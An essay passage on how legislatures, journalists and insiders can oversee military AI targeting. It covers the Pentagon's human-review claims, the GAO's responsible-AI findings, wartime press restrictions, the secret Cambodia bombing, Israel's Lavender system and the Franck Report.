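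The missile may have hit the school for a reason unrelated to AI. The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the two shared a compound until a wall was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. An old entry in a target file could have caused the error without a computer's involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, cites targeting experts who hope that more automation might catch such errors, for instance by comparing a target with public maps. Whatever the cause, more than 120 elected representatives had asked a direct question about it, and the findings that might have answered them were still unpublished more than six months after the strike.

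The Pentagon must send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, but the law doesn't require it to say whether AI contributed to any of them. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the September hearing that Congress add this requirement. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how much data the Pentagon was even collecting on the accuracy of its strikes.

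### Does a person still decide?

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Officials told the House subcommittee much the same in May. There is no public evidence that AI chose and attacked targets in Iran without a person's approval.

One official overstated the case for this position in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that, under Directive 3000.09, the department has never used autonomous systems without a person in the loop. The directive defines weapons that can attack without further action by an operator and explains how officials may approve them. These provisions would hardly be needed if the directive required an operator to approve every attack.

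In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on targeting, the guide the armed forces use for choosing what to attack. Bloomberg's reporters read the new version, which says that a person starts an action in current systems and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. The passages about AI starting actions come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they are weak evidence about what officers were doing in Iran.

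The revised document isn't classified, but the Pentagon has not published it, and the only public version dates from 2018. A committee could ask for a copy and read it outside a secure room, but its members would first have to know about the revision, which the Pentagon did not announce.

At the September hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, witnesses questioned the Pentagon's assurance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognize a bad recommendation and stop it in time, and said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that investigators might not be able to reconstruct how a complicated system had reached its recommendation.

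Mysyshyn and the Pentagon could both be right. In the imaginary headquarters, a person still approves every action even after the time for review has shrunk drastically. The witnesses did not show that anything similar had happened in the American armed forces, and they had no access to the records that would show whether it had. Feldstein also cautioned against blaming AI for choices people make beforehand. If commanders decide to accept a certain number of civilian deaths, software that follows their rule is still working under human direction.

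### Ten officials, ten projects

Congress has its own investigator, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which can question agencies directly. On October 14, 2026, GAO published a review of how the Pentagon was applying its principles for responsible AI. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* traces the review to a Senate committee report on the defense act for fiscal year 2025. The committee issued that report in July 2024, more than two years before GAO published its review.

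The GAO surveyed ten officials from ten parts of the department, each about one AI project. The Pentagon had more than 300 such projects under way. Some of the ten projects automatically identified targets, while others processed surveillance data or helped with tactical decisions. The GAO asked whether the officials' teams were following six tenets in a 2021 Pentagon memo, including real-time monitoring of the technology.

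Most had taken at least initial steps. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, as one would hope of a careful team. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from NPR.

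The GAO's findings do not show that 40 percent of the Pentagon's AI ignores its principles. The GAO selected the projects, so they may not be typical. Even a random sample of ten would be too small for a precise estimate, because four out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 percent. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about monitoring yet. The tenets are also only guidance, so a project could depart from them without breaking a rule or being unsafe.

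The GAO's survey could not have measured drift, because that would have required asking how much officers relied on a system and then asking again later. The GAO also relied on what officials told it, and people who have stopped checking a system properly may believe that they still do. For detecting drift, the three who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying than the four whose requirements departed from the tenets. If nobody records how people use a system after deployment, there may be no evidence of drift for a senator to find, even with a clearance.

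The GAO's findings about the department's oversight staff don't depend on the small sample. The division in charge of responsible AI was allowed ten staff but had only three in February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the other posts while the office was reorganizing. The working council meant to coordinate responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

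The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to write a charter for the council, but had done neither by October 22. In January, Hegseth had said that the risk of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some systems, such as defenses against drones that are already killing soldiers. But Congress can't weigh the two risks for itself if the Pentagon has only three people working on the risk from imperfect alignment.

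### Fewer people to ask

Legislators can't inspect most military software themselves, so they depend on offices inside the Pentagon that test it and keep records. Several of these offices have weakened since 2025.

The most important is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone independent of a weapon's buyers would judge whether it worked. Its director also reports to Congress every year. In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46, saying that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere. Some of it may have, but the armed services want their own programs to succeed, and Congress had set up the office because it didn't want to rely on them to judge those programs.

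That October, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered almost everyone in the department to go through its central legislative affairs office before communicating with Congress on official business. The services and agencies had previously handled many of these contacts themselves. The Pentagon said the change would make its answers more accurate and responsive, and a single office could stop two branches from giving contradictory replies. But contradictory replies can be useful to an investigator. The court that supervised the NSA learned about the alert list because an account from the operations side didn't match the official reports.

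The Pentagon has also moved its main AI office. It used to report to the deputy secretary and now sits under Michael's research and engineering office. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move helps it deliver AI faster. The move also places the people who promote responsible use under an official whose job is to get new technology into service.

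Records of civilian harm have also worsened. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and stopped funding a platform for data on it. A senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Klasing noted that the military now has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to wrongly targeting civilians, so it might be unable to answer Congress even if it wanted to.

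Congress is partly responsible for the quality of the reports it receives from the Pentagon. It required just over 500 in 2000 and more than 1,400 by 2020, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, which relays an article from DefenseScoop. The Pentagon has started using AI to write some of them, and one team called an AI-generated document the best report it had written in five years. It is unclear how officials check these drafts for accuracy. If they don't, a committee could be relying on an unverified AI draft to learn how well people supervise AI systems.

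Congress can still put pressure on the Pentagon through confirmation hearings. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems for all the services (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Two months later, its organizers were still setting deadlines to firm up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer is supposed to lead the command, and the Senate has to confirm anyone appointed to that rank. Senators could use the hearing to get a specific promise about human review, and then hold the new commander to it.

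Members of both parties have raised concerns about oversight. Ernst, a Republican like the president, said that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not designed for. In 2025 Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, complained that it was often unclear who in the department was responsible for what. In September 2026 three senior Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that recent events had made them worry that agencies were putting speed ahead of governance.

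### Britain's Parliament and the new AI laws

Most legislatures have weaker rights than Congress. In Britain, for example, no law requires the Ministry of Defence to send Parliament a regular list of approved autonomous weapons. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material but mainly oversees the intelligence agencies. The House of Commons Defence Committee can question ministers about the armed forces, but it has no general right to see classified documents.

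A special committee of the House of Lords investigated AI in weapons and published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. It held its inquiry in public and heard from critics as well as officials, so it could explain the subject to voters, which a secret briefing can't do. It found that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and recommended adopting one. The government declined, partly for diplomatic reasons, since countries were still arguing about definitions at the United Nations. The refusal left Parliament without a defined category of weapons that it could ask ministers to count.

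The new laws on AI won't fill the gap, because legislators wrote most of them for civilian uses. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. The EU had a legal reason to exclude them, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. If an army buys a general-purpose model that is also sold to the public, the Act still covers the civilian product, so a regulator may know a good deal about the model but nothing about how the army uses it.

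The American state laws don't try to regulate military operations either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them remove details to protect national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act allows redactions for similar reasons. An explained redaction creates only a shallow secret, because readers can see that something is missing. Because the EU's law excludes military AI, it doesn't require armies to publish anything.

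### Could Congress look in secret?

A government can brief legislators in private if it fears that an enemy would read what they are told. Britain and France both did this in the world wars, and they briefed whole chambers instead of just a few leaders.

During the Second World War, the House of Commons regularly cleared the public and the press from its galleries and debated in secret, with no published record. On April 23, 1942, Churchill used one of these sessions to tell members that Italian divers had crippled two British battleships in the harbor at Alexandria four months earlier. He told hundreds of politicians this even though the navy was trying to hide the damage from Italy. But he never told the House that Britain was reading German ciphers. Secret sessions gave members bad news they would otherwise have missed, but ministers decided what to tell them.

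France's experience in the First World War is more encouraging, because legislators were able to act on secret information, though slowly. In August 1915 Émile Driant, a member of the Chamber of Deputies who was commanding troops near Verdun, warned the Chamber's president that the defenses there were weak. The Chamber's army committee investigated, and the war minister asked the commander in chief, Joseph Joffre, for an explanation. Joffre denied the problem and demanded the names of the officers who had complained outside the chain of command. The Germans attacked Verdun in February 1916, and Driant died on the second day.

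That June the deputies met in secret for the first time in the war, discussed the correspondence, and voted to send their own inspectors to the armies. After another secret session that winter, the government removed Joffre from command. Other failures had also damaged him, so the deputies were not solely responsible. But the deputies could bring down the government, so ministers had to take their views seriously even when voters couldn't hear them.

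Congress can't dismiss a president in that way, but it controls spending, and both chambers have rules for meeting in secret. A secret session would let far more than eight members hear about a sensitive program. It would also make leaks more likely, and it may not suit details an enemy could use at once, such as the weaknesses of a missile defense. Average review times from the previous quarter are less dangerous to share, especially if a committee gets them late or combined across several headquarters.

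Ministers can't disclose drift they haven't noticed, even in a secret session. To find it, Congress would need people who know what to ask for. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had its own technical staff and borrowed experts from the weapons laboratories, but Congress closed its general Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The GAO has rebuilt some of this expertise. A small team of cleared engineers attached to the defense committees could do more by examining the software's logs instead of asking officials to describe them. The executive branch largely controls who can see special access programs, so Congress might have to write the team's access into law.

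Such a team would be more useful if Congress also told the Pentagon what to record. Mysyshyn wants tests under realistic time pressure that check whether operators can interrupt a system and whether investigators can trace its decisions. A yearly report could also include how many recommendations officers received and how often they rejected them. Keeping these records would give commanders some extra work, but the engineers couldn't interpret the figures without the underlying data.

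Congress might also leave most of its scrutiny until a war is over. The political scientist Michael Colaresi makes the best case for this in *Democracy Declassified* (2014). He accepts that a democracy needs secrets, but points out that voters have little reason to trust leaders who can hide their mistakes forever. His solution is oversight after the fact, through legislative inquiries, freedom of information laws and a free press. Leaders who expect the facts to come out later have a reason to behave in the meantime, so the public has a reason to support them. Colaresi finds that democracies with stronger oversight of this kind have tended to do better in international disputes.

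His evidence undermines the common claim that oversight makes a country weaker. It doesn't prove that oversight causes success, because democracies with strong legislatures and open records may also be richer or better governed in other ways. The incentive he describes also works best on leaders who know they are hiding something. A minister who believes that officers are still checking every recommendation has no reason to fear a later inquiry. And if the headquarters never logged how long officers spent on each recommendation, investigators five years later would have to rely on the officers' memories.

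## What can journalists report about AI in wartime?

Colaresi's kind of oversight needs a free press as well as a strong legislature. A government at war can restrain reporters by banning them from publishing, keeping them away from officials and places, pursuing their sources, or cutting off independent data such as satellite images.

Each of these restraints would hide different signs that AI systems were slipping from human direction. A ban on publishing keeps readers from putting separate facts together, as the Office of Censorship's requests to editors did during the Manhattan Project. Reporters who lose access miss the small facts that nobody bothers to leak, such as an officer's remark that the queue has grown since spring. Pursuing sources keeps reporters from getting figures that only an insider can supply, such as the average review time or the share of recommendations that officers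 reject. Without satellite images, reporters have trouble counting strikes or finding mistaken ones.

Even when a reporter gets past every restraint and publishes a secret, the public may not react. That happened in 1969, when the New York Times revealed that the United States was secretly bombing Cambodia.

### A secret on the front page

On March 18, 1969, American B-52s began bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, a neutral country next to South Vietnam. President Nixon had ordered the raids, and his administration told only a handful of sympathetic members of Congress. By the Pentagon's later count, the bombers flew 3,630 missions there over fourteen months and dropped more than 100,000 tons of bombs.

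The administration had a diplomatic reason for secrecy. Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, seemed willing to tolerate attacks on the North Vietnamese as long as he didn't have to take a public position, and an announcement might have forced him to object. Historians still disagree about how far he consented. North Vietnam was unlikely to complain, because it denied having troops in Cambodia. But the secrecy did little to protect the bombers, because the North Vietnamese soldiers already knew about the bombing.

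William Beecher, who covered the Pentagon for the Times, found out anyway. Fifty-two days after the first raid, on May 9, the paper ran his story on its front page. He wrote that B-52s had recently hit enemy supply dumps and camps in Cambodia and that the Cambodian government had not protested. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were furious. The FBI tapped the phone of one of Kissinger's aides that day. By early 1971, its hunt for this and other leaks had extended to thirteen officials and four journalists, including Beecher.

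Otherwise, the story had little effect. Congress held no hearings, other newspapers did little with it, and the administration didn't confirm it. Beecher's sources were anonymous, and readers couldn't tell whether he was describing a few raids or the start of a long campaign.

Meanwhile, the Air Force was falsifying its own records. Officers briefed the bomber crews on targets in South Vietnam, then privately told the pilots and navigators to expect new directions in flight from radar stations on the ground. The radar operators guided the planes and told the crews when to drop their bombs. Major Hal Knight supervised the radar crew at Bien Hoa, near Saigon. A courier brought him the real coordinates before each mission. Afterward, Knight burned the papers that showed them and filed a false report that the bombs had fallen on South Vietnam. A few senior officials received the true information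 through a separate channel. Anyone else with a clearance who looked up the missions would have found the false entries and could have repeated them to Congress in good faith.

In April 1970 Nixon sent ground troops into Cambodia. He told the country on television that the United States had until then left North Vietnamese bases there alone out of respect for Cambodian neutrality. Beecher had reported otherwise less than a year earlier, but few people challenged the president.

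The secret lasted until Knight, who had left the Air Force, wrote to Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin. On July 16, 1973, more than four years after Beecher's article, Knight told the Senate Armed Services Committee how he had burned the records. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger confirmed the raids the same day. The Pentagon had recently sent the committee secret bombing statistics that omitted the raids.

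Knight had taken part in the deception and was willing to be named, so he was much harder to ignore than Beecher's anonymous sources. His timing was also better, because by 1973 the Watergate scandal had made Congress more inclined to believe that Nixon's officials had lied to it.

An accurate report about AI could easily go largely unnoticed, as Beecher's did, because an officer spending half a minute on an approval is a duller story than a bombing campaign. The imaginary headquarters with its ten officers also wouldn't need to burn any records, since they would correctly show that an officer had approved every action. Nobody there would feel guilty about having falsified them.

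### When can a court stop a story?

On June 13, 1971, the New York Times began printing parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret 7,000-page history of how the United States had become involved in Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, a defense analyst who had worked on the study, had copied it and given it to the paper. The Nixon administration won a temporary court order stopping the Times from printing more, and sued the Washington Post when it started publishing parts too.

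On June 30 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. It held that the government bears a heavy burden when it asks a court to ban a story in advance, and that the government had not met it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

Figures showing that AI systems were slipping from human direction would rarely meet that standard. In 1931 the court had suggested that a government at war could stop a paper from printing when troopships would sail. Last quarter's average review time would be far less useful to an enemy than those sailing dates. Judges can still be cautious about weapons. In 1979 a judge barred the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The ban lasted about six months, until the government dropped the case because others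 had printed similar information.

The Pentagon Papers ruling protects a newspaper that already has a secret, but it doesn't help a reporter get one. An American president who wants less coverage of a war therefore has more to gain from restricting access, sources and data than from asking a judge to stop a story. The ruling also left open whether the government could prosecute a newspaper after publication.

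### An escort in the corridor

Reporters with Pentagon badges used to walk the building's ordinary corridors on their own and drop in on officials. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department introduced credential rules that let it treat reporters who sought unauthorized information as security risks. Most large news organizations handed in their badges rather than agree to the rules, and the New York Times sued that December.

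Judge Paul Friedman ruled for the Times on March 20, 2026, about three weeks into the war with Iran. He found that the rules violated journalists' rights to free speech and due process. The Pentagon then closed the Correspondents' Corridor, where reporters had worked, and promised them space in an annex. *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also required an escort for every visit. On April 9 Friedman ruled that the Pentagon was still violating reporters' rights. But later that month an appeals court voted two to one to allow the escorts while the case continued. It kept them in place in July by the same vote, CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* reports.

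Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that unescorted access had led to regular leaks of classified information and that there had been a "meaningful reduction" since the change. His statement, quoted in the Associated Press's *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule* (2026), gives no figures. Even if he is right, the leaks that stopped would include embarrassing ones as well as dangerous ones. Judge Michelle Childs, who dissented in April, wrote that reporters can hardly verify sources or speak candidly "with an escort looming over their shoulders".

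Wall Street Journal reporters still learned about a major dispute months after giving up their Pentagon badges. On February 23, 2026, the paper revealed that the country's highest-ranking military officer and other Pentagon officials had told President Trump that a long campaign against Iran would be risky.

Journalists' access to the military probably matters more for reporting slow changes than for reporting crimes, because someone determined to expose a crime can contact a reporter without it. An officer who is only a little uneasy about how fast she has to approve an AI system's recommendations is unlikely to arrange a secret meeting, but she might mention it to a reporter she sees every week.

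### Who told the reporter?

The Journal's article led to a leak investigation. On March 4, in the first week of the war, the paper received subpoenas for its reporters' records, according to CBS News' *Justice Department defends decision to subpoena Wall Street Journal reporters*. The Justice Department later tried to make three of the Journal's journalists testify before a grand jury, which hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring criminal charges. It sent a similar order to Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post.

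*Trump's DOJ withdrew subpoenas targeting Washington Post and WSJ reporters* (Stelter and Rabinowitz, 2026) cites officials who said Trump had personally pushed for these subpoenas. He had handed the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, a stack of printed articles with the word "Treason" written on it. The newspapers fought the subpoenas in sealed court proceedings. The Spokesman-Review's *DOJ issued subpoenas to force Post, WSJ reporters to testify* reports that the government withdrew them in June, before any of the journalists had testified.

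In January the FBI had also searched the home of Hannah Natanson, another Post reporter, and taken her phone, laptops and hard drives while investigating a government contractor. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation* records a February subpoena to Matthew Cole, who objected to it in June. In July the Justice Department defended subpoenas to New York Times reporters in a statement that The Right Scoop's *DOJ responds to NY Times over reporters being subpoenaed* (2026) reproduces.

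In April 2025, the Justice Department gave itself more freedom to seek reporters' records in leak investigations by dropping a Biden administration policy that protected them. The replacement policy still calls for narrowly drawn subpoenas and a presumption that journalists will get advance notice, according to the Associated Press's *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters’ grand jury testimony, sources say* (2026).

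Blanche said that reporters were not the targets and that leaks put soldiers' lives at risk, as some do. In April Trump threatened to jail journalists who had reported that a second American officer was missing after Iran shot him down, according to a log of the war kept by CPJ (2026), a press-freedom group. If the Iranians didn't know a second man was missing, the story could have helped them find him. The danger from the Journal's article is less obvious because it described advice the president received before the war, though an enemy might learn something from the generals' worries.

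Nobody can count the officials who read about these cases and decided not to call a reporter. Whoever told the Journal about the warnings to Trump may have hoped to prevent a war, but someone who knew only that review time had fallen by half could face a similar legal risk and have much less reason to take it.

### Pictures from space

Commercial satellite images let reporters check claims about a war without the military's help. After the strike on the school in Minab, news organizations used images from Planet Labs, a California company, to confirm that the attack had badly damaged both the school and the neighboring naval compound, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. The images couldn't show whether software had recommended the target, but they gave members of Congress a confirmed event to ask about.

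Soon after the war started, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and Iraq by four days. It then extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran and nearby allied bases. The company said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images to attack allied personnel and civilians. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reports that Planet said no government had ordered the change. Vantor, its main American competitor, limited who could order or buy images of some areas. It promised not to delay images of Iran for journalists, but it has never given news outlets images of American or allied forces. Both companies have US government contracts.

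In early April, Planet went much further, this time at the government's request, announcing that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding region until the war ended, including pictures taken since March 9. It would release some case by case. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that the Pentagon would not comment on whether it had asked companies to restrict images. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security nonprofit, said in *It probably will start a precedent* that the decision seemed to affect the American public's understanding of the war more than the battlefield.

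She has a good point about pictures of Iran. The Iranians don't need an American satellite to find out which of their own buildings the United States has hit, and a two-week delay already makes an image much less useful for finding troops or ships that move. The argument for secrecy is stronger for pictures of American bases, because even an old one could help Iran work out which of its missiles had got through.

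SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) indicates that Planet had restored its service by early July. In November, however, the New York Times reported new pressure from the administration on satellite companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). On November 30, Euronews' Hungarian-language story *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that images of the Middle East war were being withheld at Washington's request.

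A researcher with regular images could try to check an official figure, such as the 13,000 targets Cameron Stanley described to Congress, or look for a rise in strikes on schools and clinics. Neither finding would prove that human review had weakened, because a commander can order more strikes or accept more risk while his officers still check every target carefully. But if strikes tripled and the staff stayed the same size, a reporter would have good reason to ask how long officers were spending on each strike.

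### Israel's military censor

Israel is much stricter about publication than the United States. News organizations there must submit articles with new information about security to a military censor, who can delete passages or block the whole article. The organizations are not allowed to tell readers what the censor has removed.

Israel's military censor blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700 others, according to *+972 and Local Call*, a profile by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Dissenter's *Military Censorship While Israel And The US Wage War On Iran* reports that in 2024, with Israel fighting in Gaza and elsewhere, the censor blocked 1,635 articles and cut parts of another 6,265, or about 21 a day in total. *15 articles a day* (Brison, 2026) reports that more than 5,000 were banned or redacted in 2025, with a peak during that year's war with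 Iran. All these figures come from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication that strongly opposes the censorship.

Israel's censorship system has a real military purpose. Ziv's *How Israel is censoring damage reporting about the war on Iran* describes how the rules barred journalists from publishing exactly where Iranian missiles landed during the 2026 war. That information could help Iran correct its aim. Lax's *The Truth About Israel's Wartime Censorship* (2026) rejects the claim that the restrictions are meant to hide the damage.

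The censor isn't allowed to cut something just because it would harm the country's reputation. But according to CPJ (2025), it stopped +972 from attributing certain quotes to unnamed sources affiliated with the military, which the magazine saw as an attempt to make the quotes seem less reliable. A cut like that could ruin a story about weak human review, because readers have to believe the source actually did the reviewing.

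Journalists also censor themselves. Meron Rapoport, an editor at +972's Hebrew sister site, Local Call, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that its staff don't investigate many things because they know they couldn't publish them. The censor's statistics don't include these stories. Gideon Levy, a columnist for the newspaper Haaretz, told the Columbia Journalism Review that self-censorship has done more than the censor to promote the government's line.

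### Twenty seconds for each target

Yet Israeli journalists have produced the best account so far of weakened human review during a war. On April 3, 2024, less than six months into the war in Gaza, +972 and Local Call revealed a targeting system called Lavender. It used machine learning to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) reports interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand experience of AI targeting. They said the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. One normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure it was a man.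 The officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases.

Ten officers working eight hours a day could check all 37,000 names in under three days at 20 seconds a name, but would need more than five weeks at five minutes a name. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The well-known figure of 20 seconds rests on little testimony. Abraham attributed it to one officer. An officer quoted by the news site Ednews, possibly the same one, also said 20 seconds and described having "zero added-value as a human" apart from stamping approval. Later that month, a follow-up in +972 Magazine attributed the figure to "intelligence officers". The number may be right, but it is an estimate from memory, and an average from the army's computers could be higher or lower.

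The IDF denied the central claim, telling the Guardian in writing that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. The Guardian had early access to Abraham's material. The IDF described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. Its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

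Both sides could be partly right. The army described what its directives required and the officers described what they did, and staff in a hurry can follow a rule in form while checking very little. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the two accounts partly consistent and asks what happened after the machine first assessed a target. If another team checked the names again before a strike, a 20-second check would be less alarming. But the army also denied using AI to identify militants, which directly contradicts the officers and can't be explained by hurried checking.

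### How Abraham got the story

Israel drafts many of its citizens, so a great many people know something about how its army works. Some of Abraham's sources had joined or rejoined the intelligence services after the October 2023 attack and were soon appalled by what they were doing. Others saw nothing wrong with their work and were happy to explain it when Abraham, a fellow Israeli, called them. This second group could be especially useful for finding drift, because people who consider a practice normal have no reason to hide it and may describe a 20-second check without realizing that it is news.

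Abraham also had to convince the censor. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he explains that an officer goes through a story with an editor over the phone, paragraph by paragraph. Abraham often searches obscure Hebrew publications for an earlier mention of the subject, because the censor finds it harder to block something already in print. He interviews more people than he needs, so that he can still run a story if he loses a few testimonies. When he has no documents, he wants at least three sources for a serious claim and often gets more.

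In 2021 "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, published a book on AI in warfare. He complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Anyone could then have read that a senior officer thought people were slowing down these decisions, but few readers would have known that his army was about to act on the idea.

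The censor checks for harm to security, not for factual errors, so its approval doesn't show that the article is true. Readers also saw only what the censor would allow. Abraham believes the reality is worse than anything he has published. He may be right, but he says openly that he looks for war crimes, and officers who checked their targets carefully would have had less to tell him.

Abraham reported the number of people marked, one officer's review time and an error rate, but he could not get the records that would show how many reviewers there were, what share of names they rejected, or whether all the teams worked in the same way. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. No public record shows that the army has released its review times.

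Lavender is also an imperfect example of drift. According to Abraham's sources, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt the system's lists, so someone decided to reduce the checking. Experts who spoke to +972 stressed that people had made the decisions behind the killing, including how many civilian deaths to accept. The officers could therefore describe a policy. If review times had instead fallen by a second or two each week without a new order, most of them might not have noticed anything to report.

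### What came of it

The Lavender article drew far more attention than Beecher's had. According to Abraham, officials at the United Nations and the White House responded to it, and much of the foreign press was shocked. In Israel the reaction was quieter and often favorable. Some news outlets there presented the system as impressive army technology. An Israeli reader could know what Abraham had reported and still see no reason to object, especially with hostages in Gaza and the attack so recent.

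He had more effect with a later story about Unit 8200 storing a huge collection of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Israeli news outlets doubted it at first, but Microsoft investigated, confirmed the main findings and cut off the unit's access to the technology it had used. Microsoft could investigate and withdraw its own service, but no outsider had comparable access to Lavender.

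## What happens to insiders who object in wartime?

Abraham could report on Lavender only because six officers agreed to talk to him. Before an insider's objection reaches the public, the insider has to recognize a problem, find a lawful way to report it, accept the likely consequences, and persuade an outsider that the problem is real, and war makes each of these harder.

Suppose a captain at the imaginary headquarters notices that she now has only 29 seconds for each recommendation. Compartmentalization may keep her from learning the system's error rate or whether another team checks the targets after her. She would naturally tell her commander, but his superiors may judge him by how many targets he hits. If she goes outside the chain of command, she risks her career and possibly prison, and her colleagues may think she is endangering soldiers. A reporter who hears her story can't check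 it against the records.

Some scientists on the Manhattan Project were much better placed to object. They understood the bomb better than their superiors did, and a few were famous enough to get appointments in Washington. They objected to how the government planned to use the bomb, not to a loss of control, but they had to get past the same kind of secrecy.

### Seven scientists in Chicago

On June 2, 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago on the views of the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Stimson on atomic policy. The committee wanted to use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Gosling describes a flurry of activity after the briefing. By June 11, seven scientists had written a response. Their leader was James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933.

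In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. They estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.) They saw an international agreement as the only real protection, and warned that a surprise attack on a Japanese city could destroy the trust it would need. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could then use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

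The scientists also argued that even readers who thought such an agreement was hopeless should want the United States to delay revealing the bomb, because its rivals would start racing in earnest once they knew it worked.

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton had attached a note saying that it took no account of the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next. Four days later, a scientific panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

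The panel had considered a demonstration, so officials did hear the main idea. But nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, later recalled feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall". The scientists could talk to someone in Washington, but they never got a reaction.

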